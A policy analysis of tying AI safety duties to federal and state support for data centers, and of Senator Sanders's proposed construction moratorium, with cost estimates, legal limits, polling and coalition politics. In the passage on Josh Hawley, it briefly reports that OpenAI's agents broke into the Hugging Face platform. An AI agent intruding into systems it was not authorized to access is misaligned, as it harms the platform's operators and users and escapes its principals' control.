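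The institute would prefer to ban data centers on federal land. If they are allowed, *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that they be publicly owned and serve public research. Under these conditions, OpenAI and its competitors could not use the land for their own commercial training, and state and local governments could reject projects that draw on their water or power lines.

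That local veto would weaken any bargain over safety. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) reports that officials are using federal land partly to overcome local opposition. If a county could still block a project, federal land would save developers less time, so they would accept fewer safety duties in exchange for it.

The institute's enforcement rules would be more useful for a safety bargain than its list of duties. Congress could apply automatic repayment and independent checks to the security duties that IFP proposes. An auditor would find it harder to judge whether a data center could withstand Chinese intelligence than to read an electricity bill. CAISI and the National Security Agency would probably have to do much of the checking.

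### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028, and that training a single frontier model would take a 5-gigawatt data center. The company wanted the government to lease military and Energy Department land, review the general environmental effects of data centers before choosing sites, and approve short power lines instead of leaving that to state regulators. It suggested that, as a last resort, the president could use the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect important projects.

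Anthropic suggested connecting large customers to the grid sooner if they agree to use less power when demand peaks. So it accepted the principle of taking on a duty in return for speed, at least for duties that protect the grid. It also suggested charging developers, rather than other electricity customers, for new power lines, and proposed cybersecurity rules for imported grid equipment, though suppliers rather than developers would have to comply with those. It did not offer to test models, disclose risks or protect weights in return for support for data centers.

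Anthropic kept its request for infrastructure separate from its views on regulation, but this is weak evidence that it opposed safety rules. In the same month as the request, it proposed requiring frontier developers to publish their safety practices, and two months later it endorsed California's SB 53. A company has little reason to offer to take on safety duties in exchange for help it hopes to get without them.

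### Which kinds of support could carry a condition

The government cannot attach the same duty to every form of support. The table shows who controls each form, how many projects depend on it, and a suitable penalty.

| Support | Who controls it | Who needs it | Suitable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal leases | Energy, Defense and Interior Departments | Few projects | Fines, or no land for the next phase |
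| Federal loans | Mainly the Energy Department | Mostly new kinds of power plant | Withheld payments or early repayment |
| Federal tax breaks | Congress and the Internal Revenue Service | Most profitable companies that buy servers | Repayment with interest |
| Federal permits | Several agencies, including the Army Corps of Engineers | Projects that use federal land or money, or affect wetlands | A forfeited deposit |
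| Grid connection | Utilities, grid operators and their regulators | Nearly every large data center | A lost place in the queue |
| State tax exemptions | State legislatures | Not essential, but widely used | Repayment of the tax |

Leases offer the clearest legal basis for a safety condition. The laws that let the Energy and Defense Departments lease out surplus property allow terms that serve national security, defense, or the public interest. A requirement to protect model weights would easily qualify, and a requirement to allow testing for weapons risks probably would too.

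The main drawback of leases is that they would cover few data centers. OpenAI expects 800 megawatts at Portsmouth in 2028. Even if all of it were on federal land, it would be less than 2 percent of the 50 gigawatts Anthropic expected the industry to need that year.

Bidders need to know the terms before they make an offer, so a safety clause could go into the draft lease that accompanies a request for proposals. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which sought developers for Oak Ridge, included a draft lease as an appendix. At Savannah River, the winning bidder is negotiating a phased lease, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). A phased lease makes such a clause easier to enforce because the government can refuse to lease more land without evicting anyone.

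**Loans** give the government more control, because a lender can pay in stages and stop when a borrower breaks its promises. A company that lies about its security to obtain federal money could also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. But the largest projects may not need federal loans. The Department of Energy describes the Paducah project, worth more than $100 billion, as privately funded. McDonald and colleagues reported that the department expected projects at the Idaho site to be viable without direct government funding.

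**Federal tax breaks** reach many more companies. A law passed in July 2025 lets businesses deduct the full cost of data-center equipment in the year they start using it. A company with enough taxable profit that spends $10 billion on servers can cut that year's federal tax bill by $2.1 billion, instead of spreading the savings over several years. Only Congress could make this deduction depend on safety. The tax authorities cannot judge AI models, so Congress would probably need CAISI to certify compliance.

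The Constitution limits some of these conditions. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money. The Court distinguished between terms that define what the government is paying for and terms that control what recipients say outside the funded program. Under that test, the government should be able to require a company to secure a subsidized data center, but a requirement to publish statements about the risks of all its models would be easier to challenge.

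**Permits** are a poor basis for direct safety conditions. An agency can normally impose only terms that relate to the law it is applying, so the Army Corps could not refuse a wetlands permit because a developer had not tested a model. Reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act are no better, because that law sets no substantive standards, as IFP notes. Local governments face a related limit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that California could not require a couple to allow public access across their beachfront property in return for a permit to rebuild their house, because the requirement did not address the problem the state said the house would cause. A county that demanded access to a company's models in return for a building permit might lose on similar grounds.

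Congress could instead create an optional fast track for developers that accept safety duties, while everyone else used the ordinary process. The government could not take back the time saved, so developers on the fast track should pay a deposit that they would lose if they later broke the terms.

Safety conditions on **grid connection** would reach more frontier data centers than conditions on other kinds of support. Anthropic thought it would be hard to build 5 gigawatts of generation next to a data center by 2028, so at least some power would have to come through the grid. But federal energy regulators oversee electricity rates and reliability and have no clear authority over AI models, so they would need a new law. Cutting off a working data center would be reckless if hospitals or banks relied on it, so developers should have to meet the conditions before connection, when they could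 still lose their place in the queue.

**State tax exemptions** are already conditional in some places. Virginia, for example, generally requires companies to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs before they can buy servers free of sales tax. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) cites estimates that such exemptions and other tax breaks cost Texas more than $1 billion in 2025 and Virginia more than $700 million in 2024. The exemption is claimed by the company that buys the servers, which is often closer to the AI developer than the landowner is.

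A state could require companies that receive support for data centers to follow a published safety plan or have outsiders check their security. A company might respond by building in another state with weaker requirements. The federal campaign against state AI laws could also lead to lawsuits over these conditions, although a company can turn down a tax break more easily than it can escape a general law.

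### When would a developer accept?

A developer should accept a condition if the time saved is worth more than the cost of complying. The calculation below uses published figures to illustrate this and is not a forecast.

A 1-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $51 billion. IFP put the capital cost of a data center with these chips at about $45,000 per chip. Each chip draws 700 watts at its peak, or 875 watts with cooling and other overheads, so one gigawatt could supply about 1.14 million chips. The Paducah plan comes to at least $56 billion per gigawatt, including its power plant and batteries, so the estimate is plausible.

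IFP spreads the capital cost over four years, the typical working life of the chips. For a 1-gigawatt data center, that is $12.9 billion a year, or about $1.07 billion a month. A developer that has bought its chips but has nowhere to run them wastes roughly that amount with each month of delay. A developer that can postpone the purchase loses only the profit it would have made. For that case, the table uses an assumed profit of 10 percent of the monthly cost, or $107 million.

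A developer has reason to accept safety conditions in exchange for speed only if it has no equally fast alternative. Anthropic's targets for federal land allow about a year for approvals and up to two years for construction. If construction also takes two years on private land, only the approval time differs.

| Approvals on the best private site | Months saved on federal land | Most it would pay if chips are waiting | Most it would pay if it can postpone buying chips |
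|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 24 | $25.7 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 24 months | 12 | $12.9 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 15 months | 3 | $3.2 billion | $320 million |
| 12 months | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose the security and testing duties cost $500 million over the life of the data center. A developer that saved a year would accept them whether or not its chips were already waiting. One that saved three months would accept them only if its chips were waiting. If a private site were available just as soon, even a very cheap condition would drive the developer away, unless federal land had some other advantage.

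The calculation leaves out some important factors. Newer chips have different prices and power needs, and a developer in a close race may value a month at far more than its average monthly profit. A developer may also dislike a condition for reasons other than cost. For example, helping the government test a model takes some staff time, but the company may be more worried that officials will use the results to delay a release.

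Faster grid connection may save developers the most time. Anthropic said that utilities typically take four to six years to connect a new power plant, and thought that reforms could reduce this to two or three. A developer that needed a new plant might therefore save one to four years, enough to justify expensive security.

Unconditional help makes it harder to attach safety conditions to further support, because a company that can already build quickly without them has less reason to accept them. Order 14318 and the 2026 permitting act both speed up some federal approvals without requiring developers to make any commitments about their models.

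### The CHIPS Act as a precedent

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives to build and expand chip factories in the United States, and attached security conditions to the money. Recipients could not significantly expand advanced chip production in countries such as China for ten years. They also had to show how they would protect manufacturing secrets and research data. According to IFP, the Commerce Department could require security reports and take back money from companies that broke the rules.

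One of the strictest rules barred joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign companies. The AI Now Institute considers it a strong example because a company that broke it could lose its entire award. But under the rule, a breach "may" lead to repayment, so officials could choose not to demand it. The institute wants repayment to be automatic.

It considers many of the act's other conditions weak. Companies could not use the grants to buy back shares, but they could use the grants for a factory and spend the money this freed up on buybacks. The defense contractor BAE Systems received one of the first awards during a multibillion-dollar buyback program. A safety condition could fail in the same way if it covered only the computers at a subsidized site, because the company could move its riskiest work to another data center.

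Critics complained that the government had attached too many goals to the program. The columnist Ezra Klein argued in 2023 that requirements on matters such as childcare and small suppliers made it harder to build factories. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, replied that factories could not find enough workers unless parents had childcare.

The award process was slow. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC received its final award in November 2024, more than two years after the act passed. But TSMC had started building its Arizona factory in 2021, without waiting for the award. Environmental reviews could also have caused delays, and in October 2024 Congress exempted many of the subsidized factories from them while keeping the restrictions on China. The complaints are mostly about mixing security with unrelated goals, and provide little evidence about whether security conditions alone would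 slow a project.

### Would the duty reach the model?

A lease or tax break applies to a site or a purchase, but developers can copy a model anywhere. According to rebuilding.tech, the largest clusters already span multiple data centers, so a condition on one building might cover only part of a training run.

The contract could solve much of this by covering any model that the company trains, even partly, at the supported site. The company would have to protect every copy of the weights and allow tests wherever the model runs. The AI Now Institute's rule for parent companies would also help, since it would stop a developer from moving the model to a subsidiary that hadn't signed the contract.

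Belfield suggests allowing only developers that submit to government oversight to assemble enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. This rule would also apply on private land, but it would need far more political backing because it would be a legal restriction rather than a condition of support. Belfield acknowledges that the case for such controls weakens if developers learn to train strong models with less computing power or across many locations.

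Separate ownership, as at Portsmouth, is a harder problem. The Energy Department's announcement about Paducah names no AI developer as a tenant, so Brookfield cannot promise that a future tenant will submit its models for testing. It can promise to rent only to companies that do, just as defense contractors already pass cybersecurity duties on to their subcontractors. The government should also have the right to enforce the duty against the tenant directly, because a landlord has little reason to sue its biggest customer. But a landlord might resist any term that narrows its choice of tenants, especially before it has found one.

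### Would the duty last?

A signed lease could have outlasted Order 14141, but the government and the company could still have agreed to change it. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, partly in return for money the company was due under the CHIPS Act. As part of the deal, the government gave up its right to reclaim $2.2 billion it had already paid, even though that right was in a contract made under a federal statute.

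Congress could require agencies to enforce safety terms and forbid them from waiving those terms without its approval. It could also let states or competing companies sue over a breach, so that enforcement would not depend entirely on the president. Such a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate. Without such a law, a contract could still protect models for several years under a sympathetic administration, but a developer expecting a change of president might delay expensive security work.

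### Could a bargain make matters worse?

Some opponents of data centers think conditions would make harmful projects look responsible. The AI Now Institute's toolkit aims mainly to stop or slow construction, and the institute says nobody should use its conditions to justify more federal funding. A weak safety condition could be especially misleading if officials called a data center safe because its operator had passed a cybersecurity audit.

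People who fear AI itself have a further objection. If computing power is what limits progress, a bargain that saves two years could bring dangerous models two years sooner. Developers would accept demanding duties in exchange for that much time, but the duties would have to reduce the danger by more than the earlier start increased it. They plausibly could if the main danger is theft by China, but that is much less likely if developers cannot control their own models, since guarding the weights would not help with that.

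Conditions on support that developers already receive would avoid this problem. Congress could make the existing deduction for servers depend on security and testing, and states could do the same with their sales-tax exemptions. Neither change would speed up construction. But developers would be losing money they already count on, so they would probably fight these conditions harder than conditions on a new benefit.

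## Could a halt to data-center construction bring about safety legislation?

A moratorium on data-center construction would pressure developers to accept safety rules, because they could not build until Congress had passed certain laws. Safety conditions on public support, by contrast, give developers something in return for accepting rules. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced a bill to impose such a moratorium. One of the laws it calls for would require government approval of AI products before release. But much of the support for a halt comes from people angry about electricity bills, water and noise, and Congress could satisfy them without regulating AI models.

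### What the bill would do

Sanders's Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026), opens with warnings from scientists and executives, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The House version is H.R. 9442.

A site would count as an AI data center if it met either of two tests:

- it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define;
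- it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment for dense computing, meaning either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack.

Twenty megawatts is roughly the average consumption of 16,000 American homes, and a fifth of the threshold in Trump's order on data-center permits. The power test applies regardless of what the computers are for, so a company could not avoid the halt by calling a large site ordinary cloud computing. Connected sites under common control count as one, so splitting a campus into smaller sites would not avoid it either.

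From the day the bill became law, companies could not build or upgrade these sites, even if work had already begun. Existing data centers could keep running, and their owners could keep training models in them. The bill does not define "upgrading", so companies would probably end up in court over whether they could replace old chips with new ones.

Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws with these effects:

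- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

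Read literally, the approval requirement would cover a photo-editing app, so it is broader than the licensing that senators discussed in 2023, which was for the most capable models.

One of the new laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so building would stay illegal until Congress voted to allow it. Without this requirement, a president could declare that existing laws were good enough, or a developer could ask a court to rule that they were. But the requirement cannot bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without passing any of the other laws.

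The Energy Department would enforce the bill and could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines. The department would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's finances, water, energy, noise and jobs, but the bill doesn't require the reports to cover the models a site trains.

The bill's last section would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, and of computers and networking equipment that contain them, for AI data centers or large-scale AI work in any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would be exempt. Even the European Union's AI Act does not require official approval of every AI product. The bill sets no end date for the ban, which would remain in force even after American construction resumed.

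### Why a halt might produce a law

Most bills die because Congress does nothing, which suits developers who oppose a safety law. A moratorium would change what happens when Congress does nothing. Suppose a developer values the possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Value to the developer |
|---|---|
| It can build, and there is no safety law | 10 |
| It can build, and there is a safety law | 7 |
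| It cannot build | 0 |

Without a moratorium, the developer's payoff is 10 if no safety law passes and 7 if one does, so it lobbies against the law. A moratorium reduces its payoff without a law to 0, so the developer should then lobby for the law.

The argument fails if the developer can get the moratorium repealed without giving anything in return, because repeal would restore its payoff to 10. Suppose the developer holds out for repeal, and failure is worth 0 because it still can't build. If its chance of winning repeal is 70 percent, holding out is worth 7 on average, the same as accepting the law. A developer that puts its chances above 70 percent should refuse to bargain.

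Developers who fear a moratorium might also accept a safety law early to head it off. With the same values, that makes sense only if they think a lasting moratorium is more than 30 percent likely.

In December 2026 the chance of a federal moratorium was probably far below 30 percent. The bill would expire with that Congress in January and have to be reintroduced. It would then need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who promotes data centers, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Once in force, a moratorium would also be hard to repeal, because 41 senators could normally block the attempt.

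Supporters with enough votes for a moratorium might be able to pass a safety law directly. Seeking a moratorium first makes sense only if some legislators would vote to stop construction but not to regulate models. Some may, because a data center is a visible local problem, unlike model testing. But their reasons for wanting a halt would strongly affect what they would accept in return for ending it.

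The value of zero is also too low for some companies. A developer that already has plenty of computing power would keep earning money from it, and its smaller rivals could not build enough to catch up. That developer might prefer a long moratorium to a demanding safety law.

### Who supports it in Congress

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026) listed AI safety first among the plan's goals, ahead of workers and electricity prices. A month earlier, Sanders had said that local officials were right about land, water and power, but that these were not the only reasons for a halt (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*).

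Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on June 24 with nine Democratic cosponsors. Sanders's announcement ends its list of what harmful AI products threaten with "the future of humanity", while her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) ends the same list with "long-term economic and social stability", though she spoke of the "existential harm" of AI in both announcements.

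On the same day, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium, becoming one of the highest-ranking lawmakers to support one (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). His committee was about to vote on data-center energy legislation, but a moratorium was not under consideration (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*).

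The midterm elections on November 3 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress starting in January. On November 17, a group of House Democrats gathered outside the Capitol to urge passage of the bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that the speakers included Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Chellie Pingree of Maine and two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. McGovern accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Pingree talked about energy prices, the grid, pollution and health.

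McGovern is the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides how most bills reach the House floor. If he and Pallone become chairmen in January, as senior members usually do, the bill could at least get a hearing and perhaps a vote. The current Energy and Commerce chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, remained firmly opposed, according to Patteson and Merino (2026) in *Daily on Energy*.

The most surprising supporter was Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had worked with Senator Richard Blumenthal on licensing AI models. In November he included a data-center moratorium in a list of priorities for Senate Republicans' last six weeks in the majority. He was the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. His spokesperson said he wanted the moratorium to last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" with "guarantees of no rate increases", according to a Washington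 Examiner story reprinted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page.

Hawley cares about AI risk. He sponsored a bill that would put advanced models through a federal evaluation program, and he opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Yet his condition for ending a moratorium is about electricity rates. If even he does not ask for model testing in return, other Republicans who come to support a halt are unlikely to ask for it.

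### State and local halts

By March 2026, more than 100 communities had passed moratoriums and 12 states were considering them, according to Sanders's office. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted one data center that already had approval (The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*).

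New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had signaled that she opposed a broad moratorium, but in July she imposed a one-year pause on new data centers. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that AI advocates feared the pause would embolden Democrats elsewhere. Texas, which has a Republican governor, also paused permits for large data centers.

New York is a useful test of the bargaining argument because it has both a pause and a frontier safety law, the RAISE Act. Hochul signed that law about seven months before the pause, so the pause did not help bring it about. A pause with a fixed end date is also a weak bargaining tool, because developers can wait for it to end. In the numerical example, a developer that waits out the year gets 10 minus its losses from the delay, so it should accept a safety law only if those losses exceed 3. It can also avoid the pause by building in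 Pennsylvania.

The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the relocation of projects that face local opposition as a reason for a national halt, citing one that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. A national halt would also protect people who have no say over a nearby town's decision but share its electricity system and may pay higher bills.

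### What voters want

Support for a data-center moratorium in polls depends heavily on the answer choices. In a May 2026 poll of 4,118 registered voters for the climate and energy publication Heatmap, a majority supported a nationwide halt to new construction. Democrats favored it by 66 to 19 percent and Republicans by 55 to 28 percent (*Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium*). Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a Milltown poll in which people could say they neither supported nor opposed a moratorium. In that poll, 49 percent supported it, 16 percent opposed it, and 27 percent chose neither.

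Support was much lower in a July survey of 2,202 registered voters conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) asked voters which of two policies they preferred. Only 23 percent chose "A moratorium halting the construction of all new data centers", while 57 percent chose "Clear rules: transparency, community input, and protections against higher bills".

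In the same survey, ARI asked about a project that had to disclose its electricity use, pay the full cost of its electrical infrastructure and go through a public review. 58 percent of respondents would let it go ahead and 24 percent would stop it. Many voters who say they want a halt would therefore probably settle for rules, and the bargaining argument depends on this. But none of the rules in ARI's questions concerned AI models.

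A University of Pennsylvania survey suggests that anger about data centers is not turning into new demand for AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61 percent of adults opposed new data centers in their area in June and July, up 12 points since early spring. Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. That share was already large, so it may have had little room to grow. The question also did not distinguish between kinds of regulation, and respondents' biggest worries included privacy, children's safety online and jobs.

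Researchers disagree about how far AI itself explains the opposition. Axios reports that only 8 percent of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data center near their home, so most were not reacting to noise from one nearby. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* gave people a list of possible influences, including AI development, and found that most considered at least five. However, when Change Research (2026) asked voters about data centers and mentioned AI to only some of them, support was only slightly lower in that group. By then, support for building data centers across the country had fallen from 65 percent in March 2025 to about 36 percent.

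### Ballot measures and the midterms

On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures related to data centers and sided against data centers on 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the 27 restrictive measures that passed. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

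The types of measure that Bonatesta lists deal with matters such as land use, tax incentives and who gets to approve a project, and none concerns what AI models can do. Opponents chose many of the places where these votes happened, so the results are better evidence about towns with a proposed data center than about the country.

Ohio had 21 of the measures and a Senate race in which data centers were a central issue. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, defeated Jon Husted, who had sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, September's failed bill on electricity costs. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governor's race after promising to rein in data centers.

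It is hard to tell how much this helped Democrats, who were winning nearly everywhere. Mike Rogers, a Republican who had backed a moratorium, still lost his Senate race in Michigan. But politicians act on what they think voters punished, and Hawley called for a moratorium within days of his party's losses. None of this evidence suggests they think voters punished anyone for failing to regulate frontier models.

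### How the coalition could split

Supporters of a halt differ on what should happen before construction resumes. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes the conditions set by Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia, who wants a halt in his state. Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that hosted the November event, wants a national halt. On its *Congress* page, the group asks supporters to write to their representatives and focuses on water, bills and climate change.

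| Supporter | What would end the halt | A rule about AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Laws on product approval, workers, bills, the environment and local consent | Yes |
| Hawley | A guarantee that electricity rates will not rise | No |
| Warnock | Projects go ahead if they do not raise bills, pollute or rely on secret deals | No |
| Food & Water Watch | "Comprehensive regulations" to protect people, communities and the environment | Not specified |

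This adds a fourth outcome to the bargaining example. Suppose building under a strict guarantee on electricity bills, with no safety law, is worth 9 to a developer. Once a moratorium is in force, the developer should offer that guarantee before it considers a safety law, which it values at 7. The guarantee would meet Hawley's condition and give many of the groups fighting local projects most of what they asked for.

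The permitting act that Trump signed in December 2026 already meets some demands of data-center opponents by making large data centers pay for their power and grid upgrades. A company could also appease opponents one project at a time, with quieter cooling, recycled water or its own power plant.

People who want safety rules would therefore need enough votes to block such a deal. In the Senate, that means 41 members willing to keep a moratorium in place until Congress regulated AI models, even after the complaints about utility bills had been settled. Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced his bill. Blumenthal might be willing to hold out, but according to Newsweek, he has not publicly called for a full moratorium.

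The Sanders bill makes the problem worse by attaching model approval to a long list of other demands, on subsidies, union labor, climate change and the distribution of wealth, so each group has something it can trade away. A narrower bill that lifted the halt in return for model testing would keep the focus on safety, though it would probably attract fewer supporters.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes new technology regulation, objects that none of the concerns raised in the bill logically leads to a halt in construction. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* (2026), she accuses the sponsors of starting with the moratorium and then gathering enough fears to build support for it. Many coalitions form this way, and it hurts the bill's prospects as a safety measure only if those supporters leave once their own fears are addressed.

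### Whether people worried about AI should join

Writers who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether to ally with opponents of data centers. The main argument for an alliance is that those opponents have the popular support these writers lack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement sounded the alarm before it had built a coalition of ordinary people, and that few ordinary people rally behind hedged demands, such as asking companies to pause if everyone else does.

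*Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends working with data-center opponents instead of praising data centers while trying to persuade people to support technical regulation. Its author does not think a moratorium is good policy but could tolerate parts of one if it strengthened the opposition to AI companies and gave safety advocates a stake in the result. Getting that stake would be difficult because safety advocates would be joining a movement that had already won dozens of local fights without them.

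*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues against the alliance and urges advocates to save their political capital. It recommends that they instead explain to legislators how AI could help create biological weapons or weaken nuclear deterrence, and build a nonpartisan coalition for safety rules before the 2028 election. This advice assumes that patient persuasion works within a few years, but such persuasion has produced no federal safety law since 2023.

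The blogger Andy Masley makes the most detailed case against relying on the backlash. He is known for disputing claims about AI's environmental damage, but he worries about advanced AI. He says he is unsure and could change his mind. He interprets Heatmap's polling as showing that people who explain in their own words why they oppose data centers seldom mention anything like AI safety. The University of Virginia's results do not contradict this, because people are more likely to say that AI influenced them when they see it on a list.

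Masley also thinks state halts barely slow AI. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked data centers moved elsewhere. Companies train their most capable models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and Masley knew of no local opposition that had blocked any of them. Restrictions that don't stop these campuses would mainly make AI slower and more expensive to use, and the training that worries him would continue.

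He worries most that a moratorium would take the place of safety legislation. If voters see a moratorium as the toughest position on AI, a politician who supports one can claim to have dealt with the issue, and a later bill on frontier models may look unnecessary. ARI's poll offers some support for this worry, since even ARI, which wants AI regulation, tested a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that consisted of electricity, disclosure and community consent. But there is no direct evidence yet that this substitution happens. The same voters could demand both measures, and in Annenberg's survey the desire for more AI regulation held steady while opposition to data centers rose.

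Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) suggests that AI companies may even be counting on the fight over data centers to distract from what they hope to gain from AI itself, since they can lose a good share of their proposed projects and carry on. Opponents of construction would then be contributing to the same displacement as the White House, from the opposite side, by treating AI policy as a question about data centers.

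*Pausing isn't policy*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, accepts that Sanders's concern about extinction is sincere but criticizes a moratorium as a way to act on it. A reader objected that the bill opens with warnings about jobs and human survival, and the author replied that Sanders's public message began with electricity, the environment and jobs (Asterisk). The reader has the better evidence on this point, because the press release accompanying the bill also began with "the safety of humanity".

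The left has had a similar debate. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes local resistance, from conservative farmers to suburban homeowners, as the start of a working-class movement against large technology companies. A reply in the same magazine, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that would not give the public control over how AI develops.

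### Oversight, China and construction abroad

Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution make a related objection in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). They argue that governments need to hold companies accountable, which a halt does not do by itself. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly calls a moratorium a "sledgehammer" that could damage innovation and leave the underlying problems unsolved.

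This is a strong objection to New York's pause, which can expire without producing any rule. It is weaker against the Sanders bill, which makes oversight a requirement for ending the halt. But under the bill, companies could still train dangerous models in existing data centers during the halt. If negotiations lasted three years, the country could go that long with little construction and no safety rules.

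Critics also expect developers to build abroad. The bill's export ban is meant to prevent this, since a foreign data center would be of little use without American chips. The ban makes the national version very different from a state halt, and Masley thinks only a national moratorium with strong export controls is likely to slow AI much. But the ban would not cover computers already installed in other countries, which American developers could rent. It would also deny chips to allies for not copying an American law that did not yet exist.

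China would be harder to stop because its companies could keep building with Chinese chips and any foreign chips they already had, so a long American halt would narrow the American lead. Sanders's office argues that the export ban would stop a global race, and the bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as willing to support a pause or slowdown. Both would support one only if other countries did the same, but the bill would stop American construction first and put pressure on other countries afterward.

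The damage would depend on how long the moratorium lasted. If developers accepted a safety law within a few months, China would gain little. If they held out, their argument that the halt was helping China would grow stronger each month, and more senators might vote to repeal the moratorium without passing a safety law. Developers that expected this would have a good reason to wait.
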